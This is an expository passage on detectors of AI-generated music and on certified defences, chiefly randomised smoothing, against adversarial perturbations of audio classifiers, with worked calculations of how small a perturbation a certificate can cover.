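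A detector can also have a low miss rate because it tends to label everything AI-generated. On human-made music from a different collection, all uploaded before 2010, AST correctly classified 79.8% of the tracks, while ResNet18 and ConvNeXt correctly classified fewer than 60%. Their apparent resistance to edits may therefore be partly a bias towards labelling music as AI-generated. Deezer's detector correctly classified 94.4% of the same tracks but missed nearly all AI-generated music after changes in pitch and speed.

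### Defences with a guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation below a stated size can change the model's output. Testing a model against attacks does not provide this proof, because it cannot rule out a better attack. The most common certified method is randomised smoothing, for which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved a tight guarantee.

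The defender adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of a recording, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Suppose a noisy copy receives this label with a probability of at least $p$, where $p$ is above one half. No perturbation with an $L_2$ size below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can then change the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The proof works for any classifier and any attack, including an adaptive one. In practice, the defender estimates $p$ from a limited number of copies, so there is a small, known chance that the guarantee is wrong.

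In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) tested the method on spoken commands and environmental sounds, using 10,000 noisy copies per clip. If the classifier gives all 10,000 copies the same label, the defender can assume a $p$ of about 0.9993, which gives $R = 3.2\sigma$. With the strongest noise they tried, the classifier gave a correct and certified answer for 65.5% of the environmental sounds. But the median guarantee covered only perturbations at least 72.9 dB below the sound, or at most about 0.02% of its amplitude. Many attacks on music use perturbations around 40 dB below the sound, which are about 44 times as large.

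The guarantee is harder to extend to whole songs because $L_2$ adds up changes over all the samples. If the 661,500 samples of a thirty-second excerpt have a typical amplitude of $a$, the excerpt's $L_2$ size is $a\sqrt{661{,}500}$, or about $813a$. A perturbation at 40 dB has one hundredth of that size, or about $8.1a$. For the guarantee to cover this perturbation with 10,000 copies, $\sigma$ would have to be $8.1a/3.2$, or about $2.5a$, so the classifier would have to recognise music under noise two and a half times as strong as the music.

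Removing the noise first makes the audio easier to classify. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) did this with a diffusion model, a network that generates clean audio by removing noise step by step, and obtained better robustness guarantees than ordinary smoothing in most settings.

A defender can also add the noise to the spectrogram, but the guarantee then covers changes to the spectrogram rather than the waveform. Park and colleagues certified 68.4% of the environmental sounds this way, compared with 65.5% when they added noise to the waveform. They warn that the higher figure does not mean better protection against changes to the waveform.

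Researchers have also applied smoothing to speech and speaker recognition, but no certified defence for a music system appears to have been published. Filters may be a more realistic first target for such a defence than arbitrary noise. A filter for PaSST has 128 gains however long the song is, and changing each gain by 10% produces a change with an $L_2$ size of about 1.13. By the same calculation, the defender would have to randomly vary the gains by about 35%, which would leave much music recognisable. Dettmer and colleagues suggest formal guarantees against filters as future work.
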